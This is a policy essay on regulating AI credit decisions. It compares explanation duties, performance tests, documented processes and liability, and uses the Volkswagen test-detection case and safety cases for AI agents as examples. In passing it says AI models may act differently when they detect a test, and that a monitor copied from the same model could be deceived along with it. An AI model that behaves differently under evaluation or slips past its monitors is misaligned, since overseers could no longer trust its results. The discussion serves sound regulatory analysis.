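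Some results are hard to measure even when they are common. A lender that wanted to know how many people it wrongly refuses would have to lend to a random sample of those it would normally turn down. Suppose it lends 5,000 dollars each to 200 people whose chance of repaying its model estimated at 61 percent, and 150 repay. The estimate was clearly too low, since it implied only about 122 repayments. But the lender had to risk losing up to 390,000 dollars on the 78 expected defaults, and few lenders would do that voluntarily.

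A single number can also miss much of what legislators want. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* calls this tunnel vision. American regulators once required medicine bottles that children couldn't open. Adults struggled with them too, and some left the caps off, which made poisoning more likely. Regulators eventually also required that adults be able to open the bottles. The religion rule has the same weakness. A lender that refuses everyone passes perfectly because no decision changes, so the regulator would have to monitor approvals as well.

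### Whether firms know the best means

The third premise is well supported when the alternative is a rule about inputs. Coglianese and Crum point out that a ban on racial variables won't end racial discrimination if the model can learn it from postcodes. A rule that made our lender delete any mention of religion would fail in the same way, because the bank statement might still show donations to a mosque. Under a performance standard, the lender could remove the donations too, use the language model only to fill in a form that is scored with a points table, or buy a different model. A regulator writing a rule in advance would probably have required only one of these.

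But a lender that rents a closed model may know little about it, and a small lender may know less than the regulator. Coglianese and Lazer assume that firms can usually work out how to reach a goal more cheaply than government can, but lack the motivation to do the work or share what they learn. A performance standard gives firms that motivation only if failing to meet it is expensive.

Firms can also choose the wrong means in good faith, and the mistake may take years to show. New Zealand's performance-based building rules contributed to a crisis involving up to 90,000 leaky, mouldy buildings. A lender could use a bad model for years if regulators waited for borrowers to default, but the error would show sooner if they tested its system every few months.

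The premise requires only that firms be better placed than regulators to find the best means, even if they don't know it yet. For tests on edited files they are, because they have the loan records and can run their own system. The premise is weaker for a general-purpose model, because the lender knows the loans but it is the developer who knows the model. A standard that applied only to the lender would leave out the developer's knowledge.

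### Volkswagen's two modes

In 2006, Volkswagen's engineers began work on a diesel engine to meet new American limits on nitrogen oxides. When they realised they couldn't build one that both met the limits and attracted enough buyers, they decided to cheat on the emissions test, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017).

American regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using published driving patterns. Volkswagen's software detected those patterns and ran the emissions controls properly during the test. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. The company sold about 590,000 of them. Around 2012, parts began to fail, and engineers suspected that the test mode was straining the exhaust system. Volkswagen then refined the software so that cars started in road mode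 and switched to test mode only when they detected a test, partly by checking the angle of the steering wheel.

In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published road emissions measurements that didn't match the laboratory results. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen gave regulators innocent technical explanations for the discrepancy. In 2017, it agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in penalties, on top of settlements worth more than $15 billion.

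The regulators should have been prepared, because a very similar case had arisen in 1998. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* describes how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued the leading makers of heavy diesel engines that year. Those engines had also passed the laboratory test, and the agency alleged that their computers changed the fuel mix after some time on the road. The makers disputed this but agreed to pay $83 million.

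AI models may also behave differently when they can detect a test. Even if its model doesn't, a dishonest lender could cheat by sending the regulator's test files to a careful loan officer and everyone else's to version B. It could also obey the law but defeat its purpose, which Coglianese calls "teaching to the test", for instance by deleting the exact sentence about religion that the regulator always uses.

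Volkswagen's engineers faced an emissions limit that they couldn't meet at a price customers would pay, and they faked compliance. A performance standard that firms can't meet puts them under the same pressure to fake compliance as an explanation duty that nobody can perform.

The best reply to the objection is how Volkswagen was caught. Anyone with the right equipment can drive a car and measure its exhaust, and a small non-profit group paid a university to test a few cars this way. A week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA announced that it would screen for cheating software from then on, according to the agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. One of the 2017 settlements required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the same type of equipment that had exposed it.

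A regulator can test lending in a similar way by rerunning edited applications on the system that decided them, without notice and with different wording each time. The lender would have to keep the system and its records available, because an outsider can't get access to a lender's model as easily as they can rent a car. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, advises policymakers to look closely at how officials would enforce each type of rule before choosing one. That comparison often favours performance standards over explanation duties, because an inspector can observe a changed lending decision but nobody can observe the true reason for a refusal.

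### Four versions of the lender's duty

A legislature could rewrite the lender's duty in any of these ways:

- Produce an explanation. The lender must tell every refused applicant the principal reasons.
- Meet a measured result. At least 80 percent of test applicants who receive the lender's letter must be able to find an error planted in their file.
- Run a documented process. The lender must look for ways its system could mistreat applicants, fix what it finds and keep records of both.
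- Bear liability. The lender must pay 3,000 dollars to anyone it refuses because of wrong data, a forbidden attribute or a departure from its own published policy.

In the planted-error test, the least familiar of these, the regulator would recruit volunteers and, with their consent, build loan files from their real documents. It would then change one item in each file, such as the person's profession or the date she moved house, and keep only the files that the system approves without the error and refuses with it. Half the volunteers would get the lender's usual letter with its reasons, and the other half would get a refusal without reasons. All of them would then try to say what was wrong with their file.

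The second group shows how many people find the error anyway. For the first group, 84 successes out of 100 would not show that the true rate is above 80 percent, because the true rate could plausibly be 78 percent. With 336 out of 400, the same share, the regulator could be fairly confident that the true rate is above 80 percent.

This test does not need an agreed measure of faithfulness, which is still lacking. If the software always blamed the most conventional weakness in the file, it would tell a volunteer that her debts were too high when the actual problem was that her profession had been recorded wrongly. She would be no better at finding the error than someone given a bare refusal. However, a lender could pass the test without giving any reasons, by attaching a full copy of the file and asking the applicant to check it. That is a good solution if the regulator's purpose is to correct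 errors, but a regulator that wants applicants to understand decisions needs a different test.

A documented process is easier to require. The closest model is the American system for meat and poultry. Inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them ("poke and sniff"), but they could not smell bacteria. Since the 1990s, as Coglianese and Lazer describe, processors have had to map their production, find the points where they can stop contamination, set a limit for each point, monitor it and record what they do when something exceeds the limit. An official who judges refusal letters by whether they sound plausible is like the old meat inspectors. Our lender could set its own control points where its system reads documents, makes a recommendation and passes it to an officer.

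Planning duties have had some success. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less foodborne illness after processors had to adopt safety plans, and less toxic air pollution in states that required factories to plan for prevention. They also warn that firms may comply only superficially, so somebody has to audit them. The duties vary widely in strength. Massachusetts, for example, required firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but didn't require them to follow the plans, which stayed secret.

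Liability does not require the lender to do anything impossible, for the same reason as in Fuller's blasting example. But few victims will sue. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs an applicant 500 dollars in more expensive credit, and one victim in twenty claims and wins. The lender then expects to pay 25 dollars per wrongful refusal and has no financial reason to spend 100 dollars preventing one. A fixed payment of 3,000 dollars for each successful claim would raise the expected cost to 150 dollars, making prevention the less expensive option.

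Courts would also have to decide what caused a refusal. In the earlier example, version B refuses the file in 90 runs out of 100, but in only 50 without the sentence about religion. By the simplest count, religion accounts for 40 of the 90 refusals, or 44 percent. A court that asks whether religion more likely than not caused this refusal would therefore reject the claim, even though the sentence made refusal far more likely. To avoid that result, legislators would have to let the applicant recover part of the payment, or make the lender prove that religion wasn't the cause.

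| Duty | Feasible today for version B? | How a regulator or court checks it | Room for sham | What the applicant gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produce an explanation | Yes for a letter, no for reliably true reasons | Rerunning edited files for a sample of letters | Large | Reasons that may be false |
| Meet a measured result | Probably, if trials show that the target is realistic | Repeating the test with new volunteers and new errors | Moderate, mainly by preparing for the test | A letter that is likely to help her find a mistake |
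| Run a documented process | Yes | Inspecting the records and repeating some of the tests | Large unless somebody audits | Nothing directly, but perhaps a better decision |
| Bear liability | Yes | Deciding each claim on its evidence | Small, though ignorance keeps claims down | Money, if she finds out and claims |

The planted-error test works fairly well, but it doesn't help an applicant whose file is correct and whose religion counted against her. The paired-file test covers her, provided the regulator thinks to test for religion. Liability covers her only if she learns what happened, which may require the explanation that the lender can't reliably give. None of these duties is enough by itself for version B.

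### Mixed rules

Legislators can combine regulatory approaches. Coglianese and two co-authors, quoted by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, describe pure performance standards and pure design standards as "end points along a spectrum". Coglianese and Crum think a management duty can be combined with narrow prescriptions where the right response is obvious. For example, a law could require AI developers to run a full risk management system and also require any chatbot asked for instructions for self-harm to give a crisis line number.

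For version B, a reasonable mixture would start with a documented process, because the lender has to look for problems nobody has listed yet. A paired-file standard would set a minimum requirement for the attributes that discrimination law already names. Each applicant would get her data, the procedure and a chance to correct mistakes. If the lender failed the paired-file test, the regulator could order specialists to examine the model.

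A duty to use readable models would also be useful for some decisions. Like other mandated mechanisms, it has the drawback that legislators may fix a method just before a better one arrives. But it is easy to enforce, unlike an explanation duty, because an inspector can ask for the points table and work through ten files by hand. The duty makes most sense where the data come in meaningful columns, readable models perform about as well as others, and people need to check the result themselves, as with a cut in welfare benefits. It would also protect readable models from competition that might otherwise drive them out.

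A rule requiring a readable scoring table would have to define "readable". A limit of, say, fifteen entries whose points add up is clear but arbitrary, and firms could obey it while hiding a complex model inside one of the entries. If a language model produces the entry "employment stability: 7 points", people can read the table without being able to follow the decision. The rule would also have to require that a person can check each entry against a document.

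### Safety cases for advanced systems

An AI agent that manages payments for a large bank does too many different things for one measure of performance, and its worst failures may be too rare to appear in a test, so neither a points table nor 300 test files would be enough to assess it. Regulators of other dangerous industries have dealt with this problem by requiring a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator makes the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it.

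A safety case can support claims about rare harms by combining safeguards. Suppose the agent attempts a ruinous transfer at most once in 1,000 tasks, and a separate monitor misses at most one such attempt in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a ruinous transfer gets through at most once in a million tasks. The developer could support each figure with about 3,000 trials without a failure, planting ruinous transfers to test the monitor, instead of running three million trials on the whole system.

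This calculation depends on the two failures being independent. When nobody knows how two failures are related, *R-BED* uses a standard bound under which the chance of both can be as high as the smaller of the two rates. Here that is 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher than if the failures were independent. The chance could be that high if the monitor is a copy of the same model and the same false invoice deceives both. Much of the argument in a good safety case would therefore be about whether the safeguards could fail together.

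Better tests help too. Kaur describes a hypothetical test that flags unsafe models 90 percent of the time and safe ones 10 percent of the time. A safe model is then nine times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. For a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts, an ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence as one pass. Interpretability researchers who can't explain a whole model might still realistically develop a test that separates safe models from unsafe ones, and the safety case could include it with its known error rates.

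Safety cases leave plenty of room for sham compliance because the developer writes the argument for its own product. The regulator needs people who can understand that argument and the power to refuse permission. Refusing will be difficult if the developer has already released the system to millions of customers.

### Choosing a rule by its purpose

Coglianese and Lazer suggest choosing between types of rule based on whether the government can measure the result cheaply and whether the regulated firms work in much the same way. Performance standards suit results that are easy to measure, while prescribed technology suits firms that are alike and don't change much. If the result is hard to measure and the firms differ, a management-based rule is often the best remaining option.

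A performance standard works well for preventing discrimination on known grounds, because paired files are easy to produce and failures are common enough to count. It also works well for accuracy in narrow tasks. Coglianese and Crum accept performance tests for an AI-assisted car brake, which only has to stop the car, but think them much harder to apply to a general-purpose model. A documented process works better for harms that nobody has foreseen, since a regulator can't set a numerical standard for a problem it hasn't identified. Advanced systems with rare and severe failures need a stricter version of this process, in which the developer has to argue that the system is safe before releasing it.

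Liability suits large losses that victims notice. For example, a customer will certainly complain if her bank's payment agent empties her account. Liability is a poor main rule for small loans, and Coglianese and Lazer note that it can also fall short for harms such as pollution.

Laws should mandate specific mechanisms where a person needs to check or challenge a decision in her own case. A loan applicant, for example, should get the data the lender used, the procedure it followed, a way to correct her file, and a review by someone with the power to change the decision. A lender can pass every statistical test even if her file contains a court judgment against someone else with the same name, and she is the person most likely to notice the error.
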